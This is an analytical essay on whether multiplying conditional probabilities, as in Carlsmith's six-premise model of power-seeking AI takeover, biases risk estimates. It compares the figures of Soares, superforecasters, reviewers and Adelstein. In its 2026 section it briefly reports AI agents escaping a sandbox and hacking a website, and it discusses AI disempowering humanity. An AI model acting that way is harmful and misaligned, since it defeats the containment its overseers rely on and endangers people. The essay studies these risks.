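The forecaster with two chains could trace much of the gap between them to the 60% for sub-step B, a number that other people can dispute. A forecaster who estimates the outcome directly also takes a position on everything it requires, perhaps without noticing, but never has to state or defend those probabilities. In the forum thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warned that leaving a claim undivided can obscure how many things have to be true for it to hold.

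### What 90% commits a forecaster to

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 90% and agrees that it requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to hold. No premise can then have a probability below 90%, because an outcome is never more likely than something it requires. The six conditional probabilities must multiply to 90%, so their geometric mean (the sixth root of 0.9) is 98.3%. If the forecaster gives the Possibility premise 95%, far above Carlsmith's 65%, the other five must average 98.9%. Even a direct estimate of 50% requires an average of 89% across the six.

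Someone who assigns a single probability of 90% to a conclusion may not be asked for their reasons, although most people would be asked if they reached about the same figure by assigning 98% to each of six separate claims about the future of AI.

A low direct estimate constrains the individual premises less than a high one does. An estimate of 1% implies a geometric mean of 46% across the six premises, but a single premise at 1% would produce it even if the other five were certain. Sceptics lose this apparent advantage when the same arithmetic is applied to survival. If humanity could reach 2070 only by meeting all three of Soares's illustrative conditions (20 years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture), Carlsmith's 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe would require a geometric mean of about 98% across the three.

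Carlsmith avoids this by denying that survival requires all three. Someone who assigns catastrophe a 90% probability can likewise deny that it requires all six premises. If 10 of the 90 percentage points come from routes to catastrophe that the premises omit, the premises need to multiply to only 80%, and their average falls to 96.3%. That is still high, and the forecaster also has to explain the other routes.

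### Certainty with a single source

Probabilities this high can be reasonable if the steps have a common cause, as the three sub-steps did when they all depended on whether alignment was hard. Suppose a forecaster is 92% confident that some underlying claim is true, and gives each of the six premises a 99.6% chance if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then about 90%, even if catastrophe is impossible when the claim is false. The forecaster needs strong evidence for that one claim rather than separate evidence for each premise.

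This answers the complaint that nobody could be so sure of six things at once. But the forecaster still has to name the underlying fact, justify the 92%, and explain why that fact would settle all six premises. The difficulty of alignment, for example, would not make advanced AI much more likely to arrive before 2070.

Some critics of Carlsmith's method do state their probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives a probability for each premise, which the table compares with Carlsmith's.

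| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Power Seeking | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

Soares's total is about thirteen times Carlsmith's, but the two totals alone don't show which premises account for the difference. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment together account for a factor of 5.3, so if Carlsmith adopted Soares's figures for just those two premises, his total would rise to 27%. If he instead adopted only Soares's view of when the technology will arrive, it would rise to 6.7%.

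Because Soares stated his figures, readers can also challenge them one at a time. They can ask, for instance, why alignment should be hard enough to justify his 90% for Alignment Difficulty. One commenter turned from the number of steps to the contents of this one, wishing that Soares and Carlsmith had said more about inner alignment, which concerns whether a system ends up pursuing the objective its developers trained it on. The commenter found Yudkowsky's claims about inner alignment plausible, but could not see how anyone could hold them with more than 95% certainty, given how confused the concepts are and how little evidence there is about systems that nobody yet knows how to build. Another replied that optimists were more badly mistaken about choosing the right objective and getting the world to coordinate.

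Others besides Soares gave figures. Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* tabulates their probabilities and main objections. The charge of hidden certainty therefore applies to critics who give only a total or no number.

### The 2021 exchange on the forum

Rob Bensinger, the commenter whom Carlsmith addressed as Rob, replied two days after Carlsmith posted the draft. He objected that Carlsmith's 5% was overconfident in the opposite direction. He thought people too often treat a low probability of disaster as the modest answer, when 5% and 95% are equally confident predictions. He also asked what further evidence we would expect to see if catastrophe were likely. If we would expect none, its absence is no reason for a low estimate.

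Carlsmith took the worry seriously and said that 5% might be too low, though at times it seemed too high to him. But he saw nothing strange in being 95% confident that a particular cause will not disempower humanity. He gave the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob's next prediction is going to be right, the world may look exactly as it does now, and we should still give the prediction a low probability. Carlsmith said his estimate would rise if he came to find his reasons for doubt less plausible, or if he learned that people with a record of predicting such events decades ahead put the probability of this one above 5%.

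Christiano answered Bensinger's comparison of 5% with 95% more directly. He argued that most events as specific as people building an AI that outmanoeuvres them and permanently takes their power never happen. We consider this one only because an argument makes it seem plausible, so we have to ask how likely that argument is to be right. This explains why 50% is a poor starting point, but it depends on which outcome we describe as the specific one. Bensinger saw catastrophe as what would happen without any surprises. Someone who shares that view will think that keeping control of systems more capable than us is the outcome that needs a special argument.

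Bensinger also worried that people in the effective altruism movement habitually understated the risk in public. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. He suspected that some people chose such figures to avoid looking like cranks, though he did not know whether this was true of Carlsmith. But he quotes the 80,000 Hours estimate as a single range, with no list of steps behind it. If it was too low for the reason he suspected, abandoning multi-step estimates would not have corrected it, because people who want to seem respectable can lower a direct estimate just as easily.

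When another commenter asked Bensinger for his own probability, he too divided the question, giving a figure that depended on two conditions. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI above 95% if the first AI systems able to match top scientists in at least two unrelated fields are about as opaque as the systems of 2020, and if nothing has already overturned the world order. He thought both conditions likely, separately and together, but had no overall figure that felt as stable. If the conditions had a joint probability of 80%, for example, his view would imply a risk of more than 76% from such systems. Comparing his estimate with Carlsmith's would also require the probability that these systems arrive by 2070.

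Ben Pace, another participant, doubted that the method produces insight. He contrasted it with the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his view takes one simple argument and examines it from many angles until he finds what is wrong with it. Pace suspected that Carlsmith had set himself a harder task than Bostrom ever had, because making six steps probable instead of certain removes most of the tools a philosopher uses to catch mistakes, even though it might seem to make the argument easier. Pace could not think of a writer he admired who had multiplied six probabilities and trusted the result, and he asked for examples.

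Carlsmith replied that he only wanted to evaluate an argument that people already took seriously and spent money on, and to let them say exactly where they disagreed. He also thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was easy to read as a chain of this kind. Its steps include a rapid increase in AI capability, one system gaining a decisive advantage, and alignment proving tricky. Since Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these steps, readers cannot tell how likely he thinks the catastrophe is.

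Carlsmith expected most people who strongly disagreed with his total to disagree about the premises, rather than accept his probability for each one and object only to multiplying them. Soares's figures support this prediction, since he went through the same six premises and arrived at 69%. They are imperfect evidence, because Soares already believed that the risk was high and may have chosen his figures with that in mind. Pace later wrote that he had overestimated how much weight Carlsmith placed on the numbers.

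In a reply to Pace, Gregory Lewis defended conditional chains as a common tool of better forecasters. He suggested that even if they give no insight, they may improve accuracy by curbing the tendency to overrate the chance that something will happen. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* likewise describes breaking a complicated question into parts as the usual practice of experienced forecasters. Its use by so many good forecasters is some evidence that it helps, but they do many other things too, and their records do not show which ones help.

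### How many things a claim requires

Carlsmith's example of the lightning, the shark and the lottery was meant to show that an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", which a good division should match. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* says that finding such a division takes "a kind of discriminating taste". The division also has to capture connections that come from the person making the argument. For example, the steps in a chief executive's very specific plan for making a company succeed are more closely linked than the same steps in an outsider's forecast, because the executive chose them and can push each one through.

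The example suggests a link between two of Carlsmith's premises, Power Seeking and Disempowerment. The misalignment premise can hold without anyone planning an AI catastrophe, but in these two stages the AI system itself is pursuing power. A system competent enough to succeed at the earlier stage is more likely to succeed at the later one.

Carlsmith's principle is hard to turn into a procedure because logic does not determine how many parts a claim has. "The catastrophe happens before 2070" is equivalent to "the catastrophe happens before 2100, and it happens before 2070". We could add a date for every decade and get a longer chain without finding a new requirement. The relevant count is the number of *separate* uncertainties in the claim, and people can disagree about that number even when they agree about the wording.

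The three alignment sub-steps show this. Each had a 50% chance when considered alone, so their joint probability would be 12.5% if they were independent. It was 22% with the weaker common cause and 35% with the strong one, which makes the three sub-steps equivalent to a little over two independent coin tosses in the first case and about one and a half in the second. Only the common cause differed between these cases. Two forecasters therefore cannot agree on how conjunctive the misalignment premise is until they agree on how strongly the difficulty of alignment connects its parts, which is much of what they disagree about.

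A forecaster can still make some progress by looking for evidence that would change the estimate for one step but not the others. A reliable tool for detecting hidden goals would make sub-step C (the developers fail to correct the system) much less likely but would barely affect A (the system pursues goals across contexts), so A and C need separate estimates. The same tool might also help developers avoid creating bad goals during training (sub-step B), so B and C are harder to separate. If a forecaster cannot think of any evidence that would affect only one step, they have probably listed the same uncertainty twice.

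### Kaufman's defence of his estimate

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers Yudkowsky's criticisms of his cryonics estimate one by one. He had made each probability conditional and had looked for omitted routes, such as reviving the frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain and simulating it. He gave that route less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are toxic. He also wanted cryonics to work, so he was not a sceptic looking for extra stages, and he had decided what probability would lead him to sign up before he built the model.

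Fixing the threshold in advance was a good precaution against explaining away an unwelcome answer, but it did not protect the individual estimates, because people can condition too weakly or choose middling probabilities even when they don't favor a particular answer.

Kaufman also defends the method in general, using the conversion funnel as an example of where it works. If 2% of the people who see an advertisement click on it, 10% of those open an account, and 20% of those buy something, the overall rate is 0.04%. Someone guessing directly could easily say 0.4%, because both numbers are hard to judge without the stages.

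His other reason is that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a plan to go better than such plans usually do. This is a good reason to divide cryonics, which is a plan with many places to fail. It applies less clearly to an AI catastrophe, because the plan in that case is to build advanced AI and keep it safe. If the planning fallacy is the main danger, the forecaster should divide the path to *survival*, as Soares did. Lewis's concern that people overreact to signs of trouble supports dividing the path to catastrophe. A forecaster who accepts both reasons has to divide both paths.

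### Does dividing a question improve accuracy?

There has been little research on this. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared forecasters who divided a task with a control group who judged it as a whole. In one of them, Edmundson (1990) had people forecast a series of figures. Those who estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately were more accurate than those who forecast the series directly. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found a similar benefit when several special events had disturbed a series at once and people estimated the effect of each.

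Other researchers had proposed ways of dividing forecasts without testing them, which Lawrence and colleagues call "an act of faith". Goodwin and Wright (1993) had warned that dividing a task can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar or more complicated than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires people. These problems could easily arise in forecasts about AI. Estimating the chance that developers will correct a system with unintended goals may be harder than saying how worried one is about AI overall.

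According to the post, these studies have little bearing on multiplied probabilities. One reason for caution is that errors in estimated quantities can go in either direction and partly cancel. Someone who estimates the Earth's mass from its size and density may overestimate one and underestimate the other. If a forecaster's errors all go the same way, they accumulate. If six conditional probabilities are each 10% below their correct values, their product is only about 53% of the correct value. People's success at combining quantities in a study therefore doesn't show whether they underestimate every probability in a chain.

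The post proposes a direct test in which four forecasters would share 70 questions, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to divide it into stages. Working in parallel, they would finish in less than six hours. The test is short enough to be worth doing, but it could reveal only a large bias. Suppose they divided 35 questions, and multiplying the stages gave 5% for events that happen 8% of the time. The forecasters would expect about two of the events and see about three, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

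One commenter thought the answer must be "it depends", because some divisions help and others do not. Another reader argued that the evidence *against* dividing questions was just as weak. The author agreed and changed the post's title, but still counted the theoretical objections as decent evidence against multiplying.

### Asking what would change the estimate

Bensinger had asked Carlsmith what evidence would raise his probability. In interviews between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put much the same question to 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change the estimate and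 had at least a 10% chance of happening.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One was whether, by 2050, developers would have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI system. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and said what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen.

These events need not be steps that extinction requires. The forecaster considers both possibilities, and the overall probability is the average of the two answers, weighted by the chance of each:

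P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction given event) + P(no event) × P(extinction given no event)

This sum covers every route to extinction, because extinction must occur either with the event or without it. The sum can also expose an inconsistency in a direct estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of the event at 20%, and would raise the 5% to 15% if the event happened. To be consistent, they must lower it to 2.5% if the event does not happen. If they would leave it at 5% instead, their overall estimate is really 7%.

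McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was by how far its answer was expected to move a forecaster's estimate, so a question about an alarming event with almost no chance of happening scored low. They compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions with later dates, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

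These results are tentative because they rest on quick judgments by only eight forecasters about remote possibilities. They also concern which questions are worth asking, and no group in the study made undivided forecasts whose accuracy could later be compared. The superforecasters tended to find concrete harms from AI most informative, while the experts put more weight on whether anyone had aligned advanced systems. But the study's experts were very worried about AI and its superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of those opinions.

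When the questions begin to resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. If forecasters revise their estimates much more when an event happens than they did when imagining it, that would be evidence from AI forecasts for Yudkowsky's view that people adjust too little when they imagine an event.

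## What forecasters' answers to the power-seeking report show

The check that McCaslin and colleagues propose cannot begin until 2030, but forecasters in an earlier project were asked to compare a multiplied estimate with a direct one. In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy values the contract, which also covered forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), at $231,000.

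The superforecasters first worked alone, giving a probability for each premise and for all six together. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where these forecasters could challenge one another's views and other superforecasters added their own. Everyone could revise their answers in May 2023, and the group's figure for each question is the median of the final answers.

Carlsmith, who published the results in October 2023, also gives the wording of an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters were told that using many premises might bias an estimate downwards, then asked whether the product of their premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Both estimates had to cover only futures where all six premises hold, so routes that the premises omit could not explain a difference.

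Neither Carlsmith's post nor the public spreadsheet of forecasts gives the number of superforecasters who answered "lower", "higher" or "the same". Four of the 21 declined to publish their reviews, so readers cannot make a complete count themselves. Even a full count would be weak evidence, because the forecasters had already worked through the premises when they reached the question, and they could tell from its wording which direction the bias was supposed to go. Asking half of them for a direct estimate before showing them any premises would have given stronger evidence.

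### Stated totals and multiplied steps

The spreadsheet does allow a rougher comparison, because it lists each forecaster's overall probability beside the six separate ones. Seventeen superforecasters gave a complete set of single figures. For thirteen of them, the stated total equals the product of the six probabilities, apart from rounding. The table shows the other four.

| Superforecaster | Product of the six steps | Stated total |
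|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The two largest gaps between total and product may come from a misunderstanding. Both experts gave the same figure for the total as for Disempowerment, so they may have read the Disempowerment question as asking about the whole outcome. Expert 9's answers also contradict each other, since the chance that all six premises hold cannot be 15% if the last has only a 10% chance given the others. That leaves one forecaster whose total was nearly twice the product and another whose total was a quarter below it.

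The thirteen forecasters whose answers matched the product probably just multiplied, so the matches are not evidence that multiplying agrees with direct judgment. Still, most of the group accepted the product as their answer, including several who must have noticed that it was tiny.

### Where the group differed from Carlsmith

The table compares the group's figures from May 2023 with Carlsmith's.

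| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Power Seeking | 65% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

After three premises, the superforecasters' running product was twice Carlsmith's 20.8%. They gave the misalignment premise a higher probability than he did, and setting it to 100% would raise their final product only from 0.2% to 0.4%. Their low total comes from the last three premises, which multiply to 0.5% on their figures and about 25% on his.

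Caution about extreme probabilities does not explain this. Moving an estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% never gives a figure below 12.5%, so that rule cannot have produced the group's 5% for Disempowerment. The group's 25% and 40% could be cautious versions of lower estimates. Reversing the adjustment for every answer the rule could have produced would reduce the group's product from 0.21% to 0.15%.

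The forecasters may still have conditioned too weakly. One who did not fully picture a world already badly damaged by power-seeking AI might well write 5% when the right answer was 20% or 40%. But replacing the 5% with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the group's product only to 1.7%, a third of his.

The group's 40% for Catastrophe is harder to interpret. Carlsmith considers this premise largely a matter of ethics, so he is less willing to defer to forecasters about it. Forecasters may also have imagined different outcomes. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the survey form he filled out to review the report for Open Philanthropy, Ben Garfinkel wrote that he was unsure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment, and asked about a world run by emulated human minds. Carlsmith replied that he mostly pictured people dead, imprisoned or deprived of resources, and that a takeover through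 voluntary trade was an edge case. Someone who imagines a voluntary takeover will find Disempowerment more likely and Catastrophe less likely, so different readings of the wording can partly cancel out when the probabilities are multiplied.

Superforecasters have also given low figures without using a chain. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 88 of them put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Extinction is narrower than the permanent loss of power in Carlsmith's catastrophe, so its probability should be lower. But the figure suggests that these forecasters doubted the outcome itself and would not have given anything near Soares's 77% if Good Judgment had asked them directly. Carlsmith concluded from the two projects that superforecasters generally give lower numbers than he does, even after engaging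 with the arguments in some depth. A tournament participant disputed that depth of engagement in a LessWrong comment on Carlsmith's post, recalling that their subgroup had hardly argued at all.

Neither project tests what happens when a forecaster divides the misalignment premise. All the superforecasters judged it as one step, and the answers they gave when working alone ranged from 5% to 100%.

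### Three totals from one group

The superforecasters' answers yield three different overall probabilities.

| Total | How it arises | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Multiplying the group's medians for the six premises | All six premises holding by 2070 |
| 1% | The median of the forecasters' overall answers | All six premises holding by 2070 |
| 2.4% | 40% for AGI by 2070, times 6% for a catastrophe by 2200 given that | Extinction, or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, through losing control of AGI |

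The gap between 0.2% and 1% need not come from the multiple-stage fallacy, because taking medians can produce such a gap without any forecaster making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two steps. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But multiplying each forecaster's own probabilities gives 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%.

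The product of the medians can also be higher than the median product. If the three pairs are 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%, the medians multiply to 25%, while the median product is 9%. Good Judgment's data contain both patterns. When the 21 forecasters worked alone, their medians for the premises multiplied to 0.9%, above their median total of 0.3%. By May 2023, after discussion and with more people taking part, the product of the medians was below the median total.

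The choice between mean and median matters even more here. Among the 17 superforecasters who gave complete single figures, the mean total was 2.8%, about nine times the median of the whole group, because five of the 17 gave 5% or more.

The 2.4% estimate allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and does not require it to satisfy Carlsmith's premises. Both differences could help explain why it is higher, though a critic might say that the same people gave a higher answer because they had only two factors to estimate. The estimate is narrower in that it concerns AGI, which the group thought only half as likely by 2070 as APS systems (40% against 80%). Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ, but questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

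The extra time could account for much of the increase. If AGI arrived in 2065, there would be five years for a catastrophe to happen before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070, but 135 years before the other deadline of 2200. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, another Forecasting Research Institute project, found that people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger disagreed less when they considered longer periods.

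### The other reviewers' chains

Open Philanthropy's earlier reviewers had a closer interest in the subject. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists twelve who allowed publication, nine of whom gave a probability for all six premises. The nine are the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and five people who work on AI or its risks (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Neel Nanda). The table shows the product of each reviewer's six probabilities, with Carlsmith's for comparison.

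| Reviewer | Alignment Difficulty | Last three premises combined | Product of all six | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 84% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 68% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 36% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 40% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 16% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Software engineer | 80% | 6% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
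| Garfinkel | 15% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The forecasters in the table all used the same six steps, yet their products differ by a factor of about two million, so the number of steps does not determine the answer. It could still lower everybody's answer, but we can't tell from the table because nobody in it reviewed a version with fewer steps. Soares used the short version, and his estimate was the highest of any reviewer's.

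Five reviewers gave the misalignment premise between 65% and 80%, but their overall estimates range from 2% to 65%. Much of that spread comes from their views of warning signs. The software engineer gave Power Seeking only 10% because he expected early failures to prompt corrections before the damage grew. Kokotajlo gave it 90%. He thought much of other people's optimism depended on such warnings, and suitable ones might fail to come for many reasons.

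Kokotajlo is the only reviewer in the table whose stated total is far from the product. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have raised his total to correct for it. But the reviewers did not have to calculate their totals from the premises. If his extra 21 percentage points came from routes outside the premises, those routes would make up about a third of his total risk, well within the share Carlsmith was willing to allow.

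The page lists this worry among the main objections of two reviewers, Soares and Kokotajlo, who have the highest totals. Their probabilities for the individual steps were high too, so multiplying did not hide their disagreement with Carlsmith. Reviewers with low totals may have been less inclined to question a method whose results matched their views, so the fact that they didn't object is little evidence that the method is sound.

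Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him much and their record was less proven on long-range questions. He added that lower numbers from them had to reduce his confidence in his view if higher ones would have raised it.

### The first two premises in 2026

Events since 2021 offer a different way to test whether forecasters conditioned properly. If Carlsmith's first two premises come true, that alone gives a forecaster who conditioned properly no reason to change the later probabilities, but a forecaster who conditioned too weakly will be surprised and raise them.

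By 2026 both premises look much closer to being settled. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that AI models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, and the Possibility premise also requires planning and strategic awareness. A recent incident is better evidence of planning. OpenAI's AI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) calls this a tangible example of how AI can go rogue. The hack does not show that the agents outperform the best human hackers or that they understood what lasting power over people would do for them. Still, Carlsmith's 65% for the Possibility premise now looks low, since the premise allows until 2070.

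The Incentives premise has also gained support. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). He was criticising a company he had just left, but his account fits the fact that leading companies are building agents, whereas Carlsmith's main doubt was that specialised systems without planning might be enough. One could still object that a race to build powerful AI is not quite an incentive to build systems that also understand power.

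If both premises are now certain and nothing else changes, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5.1% to 9.9%, the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.3%, and their overall estimate from 1% to 1.4%. Only larger increases would suggest that the probabilities given to the later steps had been too low.

Carlsmith's total had already passed 10% by May 2022, when neither premise was certain. On his original figures, the product would not have exceeded 10% even if both premises were certain, so he must have become more worried about a later step or about omitted routes. The new total does not show which. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith describes himself as "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the median view at Anthropic, but this does not show whether his estimate had changed.

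Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (TechSpot, 2026). That is higher than Carlsmith's original 5%, even though the outcome is narrower and the date much earlier. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low but worried about superintelligence, which he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align. However, he estimated the probability directly, and without his earlier figures for the separate steps, we cannot tell whether events led him to raise them.

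A higher estimate for the later steps would not prove that the earlier one was a mistake. The premises say "by 2070", so Carlsmith's estimates for the later steps had to average over early and late arrivals of the technology. Learning that it is arriving in the 2020s is new information and means there is less time to solve alignment, so even a forecaster who had conditioned perfectly on Possibility could raise their estimate for the misalignment premise.

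New evidence can also raise the probability of one step and lower that of another. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This is a reason to assign the misalignment premise a higher probability. But Pachocki also expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, which would make large failures after deployment less likely.

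*My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* gives an example of someone publicly revising a later step. After a series of incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems, its author became more optimistic about stopping a rogue superintelligence in time, but still put the chance at only 30%. The incidents had prompted companies and governments to look for fixes, and they made it seem more likely that dangers would emerge gradually. Someone who had expected a takeover without warning has reason to lower the probability of a later step after seeing smaller failures first, even as the earlier premises come true.

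## A recent five-step argument and the reply to it

The superforecasters and Open Philanthropy's reviewers all judged the misalignment premise as a single step. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, splits it in two in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Adelstein lists five things that could prevent this and multiplies their chances of failing to get a 2.6% probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone.

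Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in early 2026 with *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He claims that Adelstein commits the multiple-stage fallacy in all three ways Yudkowsky described. He also disagrees with much of what Adelstein believes about AI, and those disagreements don't depend on Adelstein's multiplying probabilities.

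### Adelstein's five safeguards

Each percentage in the second column assumes that the safeguards above it have failed.

| Safeguard | Chance that it works | Share of all futures it saves | Catastrophe still possible in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Current training methods align them by default | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| Further work solves alignment | 70% | 18.9% | 8.1% |
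| People shut AI down after near misses | 60% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

In January 2026 Adelstein lowered his probability that the last safeguard would work from 30% to 20%, after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer. That raised his total risk estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Adelstein's optimism is mostly about alignment, which saves 82% of all futures in the table. He gives a 9% chance that both alignment safeguards fail, while Carlsmith gave the misalignment premise 40%. Replacing his 9% with Carlsmith's 40% would more than quadruple his total. He is slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about what happens next (32% against 25%). The comparison is rough because Carlsmith's premise is about how hard two kinds of system are to build, and his deadline is 2070, whereas Adelstein told Harms that he meant any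 time until the very distant future.

Adelstein agrees that people can commit the multiple-stage fallacy, but notes that they also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply probabilities. He says he avoids the fallacy by explicitly assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards have failed. In Silver's forecast, he says, a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that has given no warning is still not guaranteed to win.

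He also points out that if each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59%, and that at 80% each it is about one in three. Harms quotes this as typical of the reasoning Yudkowsky warned about. The arithmetic is correct, but it would be correct for any five claims, so the argument depends on the reasons for giving a stage 80%.

### Taking the outside view on every step

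Adelstein concedes that several people he respects give much higher estimates, including Lifland, whose estimate is about one in three. He replies that if we take "the outside view on each step", many of the steps remain uncertain, so the total is still close to his own estimate. Taking the outside view means relying on general track records or on what informed people think, rather than on the details of the case.

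Harms objects that a forecaster cannot do this in the middle of a chain. He imagines dividing the next hundred years with superintelligence into one-year steps. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might find a 99% chance of surviving it reasonable. Multiplying a hundred such estimates gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The forecaster has forgotten that anyone who reaches 2093 has already lived safely with superintelligence for decades.

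Deferring to other people one stage at a time also leaves out the connections between their opinions on different stages. Suppose Adelstein thinks there is a 10% chance that a pessimist is right about everything, and that the pessimist gives each of the five stages a 95% chance of going wrong, or 77% for all five. Averaging that total with Adelstein's own 2.6%, weighted by that 10% chance, gives a 10% probability of catastrophe. If he instead averages the two opinions at each stage with the same weights and multiplies the results, he gets 4.5%. Harms is therefore right on this point whatever the truth about AI. The point undermines Adelstein's reason for staying close to 2.6% when others disagree, but not the reasoning behind Adelstein's own five numbers.

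### Alignment by default, then by effort

Adelstein uses misalignment "by default" to mean that a superintelligence built roughly as companies build AI today would kill or disempower everyone. He thinks training will probably prevent this because it rewards good behaviour in many different situations. He adds that current models are friendly and that their written reasoning shows no serious plans to take over.

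If that fails, Adelstein gives further work a 70% chance of success as well. Harms noticed that some of the reasons for the two estimates are the same. Adelstein again mentions shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, training it in many environments and reading its written reasoning, though a forecaster at this stage should be imagining a world where such training was not enough. Harms suggests merging the two safeguards into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total at 2.6% but makes Adelstein's confidence easier to see. If he would say only 80% when asked whether people will align superintelligence by any means, his total should be 5.8%.

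Harms took Adelstein's term "RLHF" too literally. It stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and Harms spent much of his reply on the weaknesses of that technique. A commenter, 1a3orn, pointed out that Adelstein was using the term loosely for current alignment methods in general, and Harms confirmed this with Adelstein. The correction weakens Harms's case against the first 70%, but it makes the double counting worse, because if the first safeguard already covers every current method, the second can rely only on new ones. Adelstein does suggest some, such as having AI systems do alignment research and building a lie detector by studying systems trained to lie.

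The size of the correction depends on a common cause, as it did when three sub-steps all depended on whether alignment was hard. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and that current methods work 90% of the time if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. Their overall chance of working is then 70%, which matches Adelstein's figure. If they fail, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 25% to 75%.

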